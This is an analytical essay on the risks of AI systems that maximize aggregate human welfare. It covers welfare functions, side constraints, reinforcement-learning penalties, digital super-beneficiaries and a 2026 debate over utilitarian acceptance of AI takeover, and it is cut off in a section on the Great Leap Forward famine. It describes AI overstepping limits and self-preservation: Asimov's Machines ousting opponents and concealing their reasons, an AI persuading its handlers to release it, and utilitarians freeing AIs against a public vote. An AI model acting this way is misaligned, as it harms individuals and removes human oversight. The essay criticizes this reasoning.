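# Dangers of AI systems that optimize humanity-level welfare over individuals

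## Aggregate welfare, side constraints and why the question arises for AI

Welfare, in philosophy and economics, means how well a person's life goes for that person. Governments and economists often combine the welfare of many people to compare policies, and the designers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system could similarly give it the goal of making humanity as a whole as well off as possible. This goal permits harm, even though it sounds benevolent, because a policy that ruins some people can still produce the highest total welfare. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is a defect in the goal or an unwelcome fact about trade-offs, and their disagreement would have practical consequences if a powerful AI system were built to pursue such a goal.

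### Welfare functions and proxies

An aggregate objective is a goal that scores outcomes by combining everyone's welfare into one number. A welfare function is the formula that does the combining. If u₁, u₂, …, uₙ stand for the welfare of the n people whom a decision affects, the simplest formula is a plain sum with the same weight for everyone:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Classical utilitarianism holds that the right act or policy is the one that maximizes this sum. Another formula, which economists name after the philosopher John Rawls, sets W equal to the lowest u in the group, so only a gain for the worst-off person raises W. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), which applies welfare economics to the goals of AI systems, describes both formulas and adds a special case of the first. If each person's welfare rises linearly with consumption, the sum is total consumption, and a planner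 who maximizes it ignores who consumes what. Since real decisions have uncertain outcomes, a system with any of these goals would in practice maximize expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

A planner cannot measure a person's welfare directly and has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as income, years of life or survey answers. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target, because those who pursue the target find ways to raise the number without improving what it was meant to measure.

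Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer who trains a social media recommendation model to maximize user engagement. The model succeeds but also increases political polarization. If the developer didn't foresee this and is dismayed, the goal he set left out something he cares about. If he learns of it and carries on, the system does what he wants but harms society. A better proxy would help in the first case, but it wouldn't solve an older problem with aggregate objectives: even a perfectly measured total can rise when someone suffers.

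### Limits on the agent

A side constraint is a rule that forbids an agent from doing a certain thing to a person, even when doing it would raise total welfare. The American philosopher Robert Nozick set out the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defense of a state limited to protecting people's rights. An agent with a goal G and constraints C first rules out every available act that violates C. It then ranks the remaining acts only by how well they serve G and picks the best one.

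This differs from the goal of having as few rights violations in the world as possible. In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is rampaging through part of a town, killing and burning, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. This is a sacrificial dilemma, a choice in which harming one person would save or benefit several others. An agent who wants to minimize the weighted total of rights violations must punish the innocent man, since one wrongful punishment weighs less than many killings. Nozick called that position a "utilitarianism of rights" because it still judges actions by a total, but counts rights violations instead of happiness. Under a side constraint, the agent may not punish the man, whatever the mob then does.

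One could try to turn the constraint back into a goal by giving infinite negative weight to violations that the agent himself commits. Nozick considered this and thought it a gimmick, because the goal would need an infinite weight and would have to refer to "my" violations.

An individual floor is a limit, added to an aggregate objective, on how far an agent may lower any one person's welfare. Unlike a side constraint against opening letters, a floor would let an official open a citizen's letters as long as the citizen lost little by it.

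Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute, writing in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether an agent may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Philosophers who think an agent may do so believe in a threshold, an amount of good at stake above which violating the constraint is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* counts this open question among the gaps in his theory, since he never explains why rights should always take priority over welfare short of catastrophe.

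### The separateness of persons

A rule that can leave more people dead needs a justification, and the best-known one begins with Rawls. In 1971 he described utilitarianism as extending to society a principle that suits a single person. It is rational for me to endure the dentist's drill today to avoid a worse toothache next month. Utilitarians reason that society should likewise accept losses for some of its members to secure larger gains for others. Rawls objected that society is not one person. The dental patient benefits from enduring the pain, but a person whom society sacrifices may get nothing. The claim that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss is known as the separateness of persons.

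Nozick adopted the objection and stated it more sharply. He wrote that there is no "social entity" that suffers a loss for its own later good, only individual people, and that using one of them for the rest "uses him and benefits the others. Nothing more." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Rawls then drew different conclusions. Rawls looked for principles that distinct individuals, each with their own ends, would all agree to in suitable circumstances. Nozick concluded that nobody may impose sacrifices on a person for any social goal, including a fairer distribution of wealth.

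Rawls and Nozick both made utilitarianism look easier to refute than it is. Thomas Nagel, in an essay collected in *Reading Nozick* (1981), replied that weighing gains and losses across people requires no belief in a social entity, only the common belief that, for example, it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article makes a related point about Rawls. A utilitarian can start from the general principle that there is reason to reduce net costs wherever they fall, and treat the trip to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is involved. Rawls and Nozick must then deny the general principle and hold that costs and benefits balance only within a life, which is a substantial premise that the dentist example does not prove.

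The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell offers a further reply in *Separate people have independent value*. He concedes that one could imagine a utilitarian who wants only a large total and regards people as dollar bills. If this person could save only one of two equally good lives, they would be as indifferent as we are between a twenty and two tens. Chappell finds this attitude obscene and denies that utilitarians must have it. In Chappell's view, the ideal utilitarian has a separate desire for each person's well-being, feels a different loss depending on who is harmed, and is torn when forced to choose. Such a person can still choose, because two things can be comparable in value without being interchangeable.

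Chappell then turns the charge around by arguing that independent desires add up. Someone who wants fudge or chocolate may stop wanting one after eating the other, but someone who cares about five people independently wants all five to live, and is more distressed by five deaths than by one. Chappell contrasts this person with an imaginary agent, Jim, whose only moral desire is that the worst-off position be less awful. Jim loses interest in one person's suffering as soon as he finds somebody who suffers more, so it is hard to see how he respects separate persons better than the utilitarian does.

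This seems to me a good answer to the complaint that utilitarians must treat people as replaceable, and

 it also tells against anyone who denies that five deaths are worse than one. It does not reach side constraints. A person can agree that five deaths are worse and still deny that anyone may kill to prevent them. Chappell's ideal utilitarian will regret the man she sacrifices, for his own sake, but she will sacrifice him. The dispute that remains is over whether being a separate person gives someone a claim against other people's use of him, or only a claim to count equally in their reckoning.

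Defenders of constraints also face a difficulty. If imposing any uncompensated loss on people wronged them, taxing them to benefit others would be wrong too. Nozick accepted this conclusion. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, his minimal state does not levy taxes even to pay for the protection of rights. Most people who find the objection to imposing such losses persuasive reject that conclusion, so they need a shorter list of forbidden acts, starting with killing, maiming and enslaving, and an explanation of why those acts are special.

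### From moral theory to machines

The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov came to this problem through his robot stories. His First Law of Robotics protects each human being by forbidding robots to injure one or stand by while one comes to harm. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), giant computers called Machines guide the world economy. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they follow a broader version of the law, which begins "No Machine may harm humanity". Asimov later named this rule the Zeroth Law because it ranks above the First.

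The Machines reason that economic dislocation harms humanity and that their own destruction would cause the worst dislocation, so they must protect themselves first. They therefore shape their answers so that a few influential opponents lose their positions. No one suffers much; one man loses his factory and gets another job. When the head of the world government asks for an explanation, the Machine declines to give one, and Calvin infers that the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy. She is content with this because she believes only the Machines can know what humanity's ultimate good requires. The story is not evidence of how real systems behave, but each step in it follows from the goal without any malfunction, and the people who lose out can neither appeal nor find out why.

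*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) treats the choice of goal for a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, as a design problem. Bostrom thought the first such system might have no rival and be able to thwart any attempt to stop it, so a great deal would depend on the top-level goal its makers gave it. He recommended philanthropy, with a significant share of the benefits for at least every human being. If the benefits were vast enough, he argued, ensuring that everyone got such a share would matter more than settling the exact distribution. This resembles a guaranteed minimum for each person, but a promised share of the benefits does not limit what the system may do to people while pursuing its goal.

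Bostrom also argued that a system with a definite top goal has reason to keep it, because changing the goal would make the system less likely to achieve it. He offered this as reassurance that a friendly system would stay friendly. But a system with a mistaken goal would have the same reason to keep it, and he warned of a "false utopia" in which something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost.

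Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. A welfare function seems like the natural way to express society's goals, and it appeals to AI developers because maximizing a numerical objective is already central to how they train their systems. Korinek and Balwit nevertheless regard it as a conceptual benchmark rather than a practical instruction. The welfare functions economists commonly use evaluate consequences and can leave out duties. A designer could add a penalty for breaking a duty, but deciding how large to make it is difficult.

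A welfare function also presupposes a complete ranking of the available choices, and society may not have one. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under some modest conditions, the only general method of combining individual rankings that avoids such problems is to let one person dictate the result. Korinek and Balwit propose that AI systems follow only rankings that are generally agreed on, and they point to rights as a common way of recording them. Their argument leads to something like side constraints without relying on the separateness of persons. They also warn that a perfectly altruistic operator who misread what society wanted would become a dictator, especially where no democratic process could correct the error.

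The role of a side constraint depends on what the AI system can do. An AI that advises ranks options for a person, who can refuse to carry out a harmful one, but this safeguard is limited. Asimov's Machines could not enforce their answers, but Calvin believes that they allowed for disobedience when calculating the next answer, and Bostrom thought that a superintelligence confined to a text screen might persuade its handlers to release it. When an AI allocates scarce goods, such as hospital beds or donor organs, someone goes without whatever it decides. A rule against harming people will therefore often fail to settle who should receive the goods, and the welfare function matters more. An AI that can act on people directly, for instance by controlling machinery, bank accounts or the power supply, may harm them without anyone having a chance to intervene. A constraint on such a system has to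 work inside it or limit its access to those powers.

Human authorities have pursued collective welfare centrally many times, and their record bears on four arguments for side constraints. The argument from the separateness of persons would apply even to a planner with perfect knowledge and motives. The other three depend on facts about planners, so they might not apply to a different kind of planner.

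Planners lack information. In Asimov's story, cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, but they cannot explain how they do it, so there is no data to give the Machine. Planners' incentives also distort the information they do get. A subordinate whose career depends on good figures has a reason to supply them, and a leader whose reputation depends on a policy has a reason to believe them. Finally, the mistakes of unaccountable planners go uncorrected. When the people harmed by a mistake cannot question the planner, publish what happened to them or remove him from office, the mistake can continue long after they have recognized it.

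## When adding up welfare favors harming one person

A planner that pursued an aggregate measure of welfare would have reason to harm people even if it had perfect information and no reputation to protect. Ruining somebody can raise the score under a plain sum, which ignores how welfare is distributed. Economists have several fairer formulas, which sometimes give different answers, but ruining somebody can raise the score under each of them too.

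### Four welfare functions and one example

Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ again be the welfare of the n people whom a decision affects, and suppose that all of these numbers are above zero. Four common welfare functions are:

- the sum: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- the sum of square roots: W = √u₁ + √u₂ + … + √uₙ
- the product: W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- the level of the worst off: W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Adding up the square roots of people's welfare gives extra weight to those who are worse off. Raising someone from 16 to 25 adds one point to the score, and so does raising someone from 81 to 100, although the second person gains about twice as much. Multiplying people's welfare together, a method economists associate with the mathematician John Nash, measures proportional changes, so doubling one person's welfare exactly makes up for halving another's.

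If the planner leaves a group of six people alone, one has a welfare of 80 and the other five have 20 each. If it takes from the first person, that person falls to 10 and the other five rise to 50 each. The table gives the scores for this case and for a variant in which the five start at 5 instead of 20.

| Welfare function | Leaving alone, five at 20 | Leaving alone, five at 5 | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|
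| Sum | 180 | 105 | 260 |
| Sum of square roots | 31.3 | 20.1 | 38.5 |
| Product | 256 million | 250,000 | 3,125 million |
| Worst off | 20 | 5 | 10 |

In both versions, taking lowers one person from 80 to 10. When the five start at 20, taking scores higher on the sum, the square roots and the product. It scores lower only on the worst-off function, because the lowest level falls from 20 to 10. When the five start at 5, taking raises the lowest level from 5 to 10 and scores higher on all four functions.

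Giving extra weight to the worse off protects this person less than one might expect. With the five starting at 20, a planner using the product could push the one person down to 0.82 before the change stopped counting as an improvement. Using the sum or the square roots, the planner could reduce that person to zero. Adding beneficiaries lowers the product's limit further. If twenty people rose from 20 to 50, the planner could reduce the one person to less than a millionth of a point.

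A designer could choose steeper weights. In the original example, adding up −1/u² for each person still ranks taking higher, while adding up −1/u³ doesn't. As the weights get steeper, such formulas approach the worst-off function. But that function favors lowering one person's welfare from 80 to 21 to raise everyone else's from 20 to 20.1.

All these formulas are limited because their only inputs are people's final welfare levels. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen named this feature welfarism. The outcome with one person at 10 and five at 50 gets the same score whether a surgeon took the one person's organs by force, the tax office took her savings, a flood washed her topsoil onto her neighbors' fields, or she gave her money away. Nozick called principles of this kind end-result principles and objected to all of them because he thought the justice of a distribution depends on how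 it came about.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, imagines taking $1 billion from Elon Musk and dividing it among 10,000 working-class people. Each would get $100,000, which could pay for an education or better health care, and Musk wouldn't notice the loss. Smith calls utilitarianism the foundation of redistribution, and many people who wouldn't call themselves utilitarians find this example convincing. He then points out that the same reasoning can also justify a society in which one person suffers perpetual torture while millions live in bliss. Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story about Omelas describes such a society, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child.

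Someone who accepts the tax but rejects Omelas must be relying on information that a welfare function leaves out, such as what the planner takes and whether the person has a right to it. A utilitarian can answer that the two cases also differ in welfare, because people would live in fear of a government that tortured its citizens. Utilitarians have similar reasons for keeping to firm rules, but people would feel this fear only if they found out about the torture.

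### Why a penalty is not a constraint

A designer might respond by adding the missing information to the score. Let V be the number of rights violations in an outcome and k the penalty for each, so that the planner maximizes W − kV. This is Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights" written as a formula, and it leads to the same result as his example of the mob. If W is the same either way, one violation lowers the score by k and two lower it by 2k, so the planner commits one violation to prevent two, and a larger penalty gives it more reason to do so.

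Counting only the planner's own violations comes closer to a side constraint. This is easy to do in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system with numerical rewards, because the designer can penalize the system's own acts. But the system learns to maximize its total reward over time, usually with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If a violation now carries a penalty of k, two violations at the next step carry a discounted penalty of 2γk. The system therefore does better by committing one violation now to avoid two at the next step whenever γ is greater than one half, and developers usually set it close to 1. A hospital system that expected to have to deceive two patients tomorrow would deceive one today if that meant it could avoid deceiving the two. A side constraint would forbid it from deceiving the patient today, whatever followed.

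A finite penalty can also simply be too small. If a violation raises W by more than k, the system commits it.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", someone who judges each act by how much pleasure it will produce. Such a system judges each action by the reward it expects in the long run. The comparison describes how the system chooses actions, but it is weaker on what the system pursues, since a designer can reward almost anything. A chess program that maximizes its reward isn't trying to make anyone happy. Still, if a designer expresses a constraint as a reward, the system can trade it against other rewards. Roff suggests that it may be simpler to limit what an AI may do than to keep repairing the quantity it maximizes.

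### Small benefits for billions of people

The worked example needed large gains for the five, but the gains can be tiny if enough people benefit. If a policy gives each of eight billion people a benefit worth one millionth of a life's welfare, or about 42 minutes of an eighty-year life, the sum rises by 8,000 lives' worth. A planner that maximized the sum would therefore let up to 7,999 people die, or kill them, to give everyone else 42 more good minutes.

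Changing the formula solves only part of the problem. If everyone starts at the same level, summing the square roots of people's welfare halves the value of small gains relative to a death, which lowers the number of deaths the planner would accept from about 8,000 to about 4,000. Multiplying people's welfare together gives zero if any one person's welfare is zero, so no number of minutes gained can make up for a death. But this formula also gives one death the same score as a million, which makes it useless to any real planner, and it would still allow the planner to cut the welfare of about 1,700 people to a hundredth of its normal level.

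The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up welfare in this way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is crushed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. The match will last another hour, and waiting will not make his injury worse. Scanlon thought they should rescue Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

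Scanlon's theory explains why. He held that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every set of principles that permitted it, and that each objection has to come from a single person's point of view. Jones's objection to an hour of agony is much stronger than any viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football. The theory applies the separateness of persons to decisions by not letting the viewers combine their objections, since no one experiences the combined loss.

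Taken strictly, comparing claims one person at a time gives rescuers no reason to save five people rather than one other person, because each of the six has an equally strong claim. John Taurek accepted this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) and said that he would toss a coin. Most philosophers, including Scanlon, find that unbelievable. Scanlon argued that an additional person's claim can break the tie.

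Views known as limited aggregation allow claims to add up when they are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposed that a person's claim is relevant, and counts toward the total, if morality would permit her to avoid her own smaller harm rather than save a stranger from the greater one. For example, someone may plausibly refuse to lose her legs to save a stranger's life, so enough people's legs could outweigh one life. But no number of football viewers can outweigh Jones, because nobody may leave a stranger in agony in order to watch football.

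Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) raises a serious objection to limited aggregation. It seems better to let one person die than to let a very large number suffer something only slightly less bad than death, and better to let each of those people suffer that than to let a much larger number suffer something slightly milder. After enough steps the harm is a mild headache, and it follows that preventing enough headaches is worth a life. A defender of limited aggregation has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Norcross added that people already seem to accept the conclusion, since they oppose lower speed limits that would save lives but slightly inconvenience each driver.

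The other objection concerns risk. Suppose that the policy giving everyone 42 more minutes of life will kill one person, and that nobody knows whom. Each person then gains a millionth of a lifetime in exchange for a one-in-eight-billion chance of losing their whole life, so the expected gain is 8,000 times the expected loss. People accept much worse odds when they drive to a restaurant, and it would be strange to forbid a policy that everyone affected would choose for themselves.

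Jones's case is different because he is already in the transmitter room and everyone knows it. Followers of Scanlon disagree about whether to judge policies with unknown victims by the small risk that each person runs beforehand or by the death that somebody will suffer afterwards. An AI that predicts harm well makes this disagreement more pressing. If it can identify in advance the person a policy will kill, that person would no longer choose the policy, so everyone's consent to the risk can no longer justify it.

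Limited aggregation blocks the trade of lives for minutes, but it doesn't block the more familiar sacrifice of one life to save several. Five lives are plainly relevant to one life, so a planner that added up only relevant claims could still cut up one patient to provide organs for five, unless a side constraint forbade it.

### Future people and digital minds

These examples all keep the population fixed. A planner whose decisions affect who will exist must also choose the population size, n. People who dislike the utilitarian method of choosing it have few alternative theories. In *Utilitarianism*, John Q (2026) observes that most of the explicit debate about population is among consequentialists, who judge actions and policies by their consequences, and that Rawls's theory of justice avoids the question.

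A planner that maximizes total welfare would choose a hundred billion people at a welfare of 10 over ten billion at 80, because the totals are 1,000 billion and 800 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called an extreme version of this the Repugnant Conclusion, in which any population of very happy people is worse than some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximizing the average avoids this conclusion, but the average can rise just because someone less happy than average is never born. Smith notes that people disagree about whether it is better to be poor than never to have lived.

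When a planner can choose the population size n, people become replaceable in a way they are not when the population is fixed. If the planner painlessly killed one person and created another who was slightly happier, total welfare would rise, other things being equal. The person killed would get no compensation, and the new person would have missed nothing if the planner had not acted. Chappell argues that a utilitarian can value each person separately, but this doesn't rule out the replacement, because the utilitarian can value the new person separately too.

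The totals can become very large when they include future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, if advanced technology used the energy of its stars to run human minds on computers. He concluded that each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10³⁸ potential human lives. He still recommended caution over haste, because the settlement could last for billions of years, and reducing the risk of never achieving it by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. For a total utilitarian, a small change in the chance of a very long future outweighs almost anything that happens to people now. An act that raised the chance by one part in 10²⁰ would have an expected value of 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million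 times the number of people alive.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and its defenders have tried to separate it from the idea that any means of improving it is acceptable. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (first circulated in 2019), argues that long-run effects matter most in the most important decisions people face today. The paper adds conditions when it moves from what is best to what people ought to do. People ought to choose an option that is close to the best if the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint rules it out and the personal sacrifice is moderate. Greaves and MacAskill think decisions about how to spend charitable money meet these conditions. MacAskill's later book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), says outright that concern for the future does not justify violating people's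 rights.

In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield takes this as a sign of progress. He concedes that the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a persistent critic of the movement, is right in many criticisms of Bostrom. But he argues that later versions, by Greaves, MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, do not face the same problems.

That fairly describes what these philosophers recommend. However, their argument doesn't cover cases in which a serious constraint does apply. In those cases, much depends on whether the constraint has a threshold, an amount of good above which it may be broken. Suppose that one may torture an innocent person to save a billion lives. If possible future people count toward the billion, an act with one chance in 10²⁰ of securing Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives has an expected value of 10¹⁸ lives, a billion times the threshold. A constraint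 of this kind would hardly ever restrain a planner that took such estimates seriously. To prevent this, its defenders would have to make it absolute, disregard very small probabilities, or refuse to count people who may never exist when deciding whether to break it.

Digital minds make the danger greater still, because they might gain more than humans from the same resources. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more happiness from resources than other people do that utilitarianism requires them to give it all they have. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss how software could come close to this. Digital minds might run faster than human brains, live more cheaply, reproduce by copying themselves and feel pleasures beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good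 at turning resources into welfare.

The choice of welfare function can greatly change how much one person receives. Suppose a planner divides a fixed stock of resources between one human, who gets one point of welfare from each unit, and one digital mind, which gets a thousand. To maximize total welfare, the planner gives the digital mind everything. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of their welfare gives the human 0.1 percent of the stock, maximizing the product gives the human half, and maximizing the welfare of whoever is worst off gives the human 99.9 percent. But software is easy to copy. With a million such digital minds, maximizing the product gives everyone an equal share, so the human gets about one millionth of the stock. Even maximizing the welfare of the worst off then gives the human only 0.1 percent.

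Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the other 0.01 percent. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It could also leave humans rich, because 0.01 percent of an economy more than ten thousand times the size of today's would be more than humanity has now. But the compromise only reserves a share for humans as a group, and sets no limits on what anyone may do to a particular human.

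### The dispute of September 2026

These arguments reached a wider public in 2026, when American newspapers and magazines took an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has many members at AI companies. On September 9, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attacked the movement's influence in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total welfare of all sentient beings, counting each being's welfare equally. He argues that if AIs are sentient and can be happier and more numerous than people, they become real utility monsters, and replacing humanity with them would be right under the theory.

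Hendrycks cites Shulman and Bostrom's paper as evidence that some philosophers are comfortable with this prospect. He quotes their statement that total well-being would in the long run be much greater in a world of "digital super-beneficiaries rather than life as we know it", and he compares the 0.01 percent reserved for humans to a terrarium. He also says that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If happy AIs survived us, humanity's disappearance would be a large hx-risk but a negligible x-risk.

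In the practical part of his argument, Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep people in charge. A utilitarian who thought that AIs would govern better, and that the vote might permanently prevent a much happier future, would have a reason to release the AIs anyway and accept some risk of human extinction, even without wanting it.

An expected-value calculation shows how large that risk could be. Suppose that a secure human future is worth 1 and a future full of blissful AIs is worth 10,000. A planner that maximizes expected value will give up the secure future for any gamble with more than one chance in 10,000 of producing the blissful one, even if nobody survives when the gamble fails. Smith says the fundamental question of AI risk is what chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange for a shot at utopia. He observes that the answer depends on how one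 values being dead, which utilitarianism has trouble determining. One might give death a value of zero, because nothing matters to the dead, or negative infinity, because many people would do anything to avoid it.

Hendrycks's evidence about who holds these views is weaker than his account of the theory. He relies on an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior, and another 5 percent because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and people in the larger group need not be utilitarians to hold that belief. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect leading figures at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with founders of effective altruism. These ties show that the people know one another, but they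 are little evidence of what those people would do. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

Hendrycks's quotations from writers on AI governance are more relevant. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who has worked at the think tank Forethought, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson of Forethought has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", though Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing rule by AIs with rule by a single human, not with democracy.

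Effective altruists discussed the essay on their online forum in a thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The person who started the thread disagreed with Hendrycks's conclusions but thought he had described the relevant assumptions fairly and that effective altruists needed an answer. One commenter replied that utilitarians can still want humans to survive and stay in control if they doubt that AIs can have welfare, think AIs could be miserable, or lack confidence that AIs would create a good future.

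These three reasons are not equally strong. Doubt about whether AIs are sentient only lowers the expected value of the blissful future. A utilitarian who was 90 percent sure that they feel nothing would reduce it from 10,000 to 1,000, which is still a thousand times the value of the human future. The possibility of misery is a stronger reason because it can make the expected value negative. If a mistake about what makes AIs happy were copied across galaxies, the resulting suffering would be worse than anything in history.

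Bostrom's argument about delay gives utilitarians a better reply. If the future could last billions of years, people can spend centuries finding out whether AIs are sentient and what is good for them, with little loss of total welfare. A patient utilitarian would therefore agree with Hendrycks about nearly every decision in the near future. They would disagree when a decision to keep humans in charge looks irreversible, which is the case Hendrycks describes. His worry is therefore narrower than his title suggests, but the argument about delay doesn't answer it, because someone who sincerely fears that the opportunity will soon be lost has no reason to be patient.

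Another commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a principle merely because it is unwelcome. But slavery is also the clearest example of what side constraints forbid, so one can condemn it without adding up welfare. Impartiality means that no one's welfare counts for more because of who they are. It doesn't follow that a large enough gain for some can justify killing others. A rule against killing any human being is impartial among human beings, and it would forbid a planner from exterminating them to make room for happier AIs.

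Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, still adds up welfare but is not impartial. It weights each individual's concern for someone else's well-being by how closely connected the two are, so a parent cares more for her child than for a stranger. The weighted sum is W = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ, where each u is one individual's well-being and each c is that individual's closeness to the agent. This gives humans a reason not to hand the world to AIs, but it protects strangers less than utilitarianism does. If a stranger's weight is one hundredth of a friend's, the agent may impose a loss of 99 points on the stranger to gain one point for the friend. Roff had noted that an impartial standpoint cannot explain a parent's special duties to a child but does guard against preferences that would undermine other people's rights or lives.

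Commenters on the forum found similar problems. One asked whether Eigenism makes sexism and nationalism correct if people feel closer to those of their own sex or nation. Hendrycks denies that his theory supports racism. The same commenter replied that a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75 percent of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

Many people still find the case against utilitarian impartiality persuasive when their own family is involved. A piece at Econlib, an economics website, considers someone who steals from her own child to promote the overall good. Setting aside versions of utilitarianism that agree with ordinary morality in practice and so don't recommend the theft, it argues that most people cannot accept the remaining versions even as an ideal to aspire to. This is a reason for parents not to use total welfare as their guide. It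 is less clear whether the same reason applies to an AI system that serves everyone, since most people want public officials to treat strangers' children as they treat their own.

Smith's September 22 essay was prompted by a blogger, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, who had argued that insects matter more than people because there are so many of them, and had drawn much scorn. He added a note saying that this was a minority view among utilitarians and effective altruists. Smith still thought the exercise valuable because it exposes flaws that people usually avoid by applying utilitarianism selectively. Economists, for example, add up what people want when they evaluate a tax, but stop when the answer becomes bizarre. He expects these flaws to become more glaring in the age of AI. A planner that literally maximized a total would not stop at bizarre answers unless its designers had made it do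 so.

Criticism continued through the autumn. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had become too open to handing the future to AI and called on humanists to take the lead. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, warned that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade governments to grant AI models moral standing, and that this would become a pretext for putting human needs second. This could happen long before anyone builds a super-beneficiary, because if officials merely believed that existing models had great welfare at stake, adding up welfare would favor diverting resources from people.

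Peter Singer, the most prominent living utilitarian, has a related worry that doesn't involve digital minds. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he warned that treating human extinction as the overriding concern can make present suffering seem almost insignificant and seem to justify nearly anything that improves the odds of survival. He recalled that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history had given Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, though he said he did not suspect today's longtermists of planning atrocities. Singer accepts that welfare should be added up, but he worries about people who feel sure that a sacrifice will bring about the promised future, even though those who make the sacrifice will be dead before anyone can tell whether it did.

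## Grain procurement in China's Great Leap Forward, 1958–1961

Between 1958 and 1961, China's leaders imposed sacrifices on the country's peasants for the sake of a promised future. Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, had launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China and collectivize its farms within a few years. The state took so much grain from the villages that, by most estimates, between 16.5 and 45 million people died, more than in any other famine in history. A handful of leaders, though not maximizing a welfare function, set targets for the whole country, used tons of grain and steel as proxies for progress, and relied on figures from their subordinates.

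### How the grain left the villages

By the end of 1958, the party had merged China's farms into 24,000 communes averaging 5,000 households each (Kasahara and Li, *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, 2017). Peasants ate in communal kitchens and earned no wages. They could not sell grain, store it at home or move away, so if a harvest failed, only the state could feed them.

In November 1957 Mao declared that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. He then turned on colleagues who wanted a slower pace. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had to confess their mistakes in public, and the leader of Henan province lost his post. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials responded by competing to report the largest harvest. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan reported a wheat yield of about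 15 tons per hectare, many times what Chinese fields normally produced. By late September the highest reported yields were 64 tons per hectare for wheat and 450 for rice. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated that year's harvest, Jilin by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

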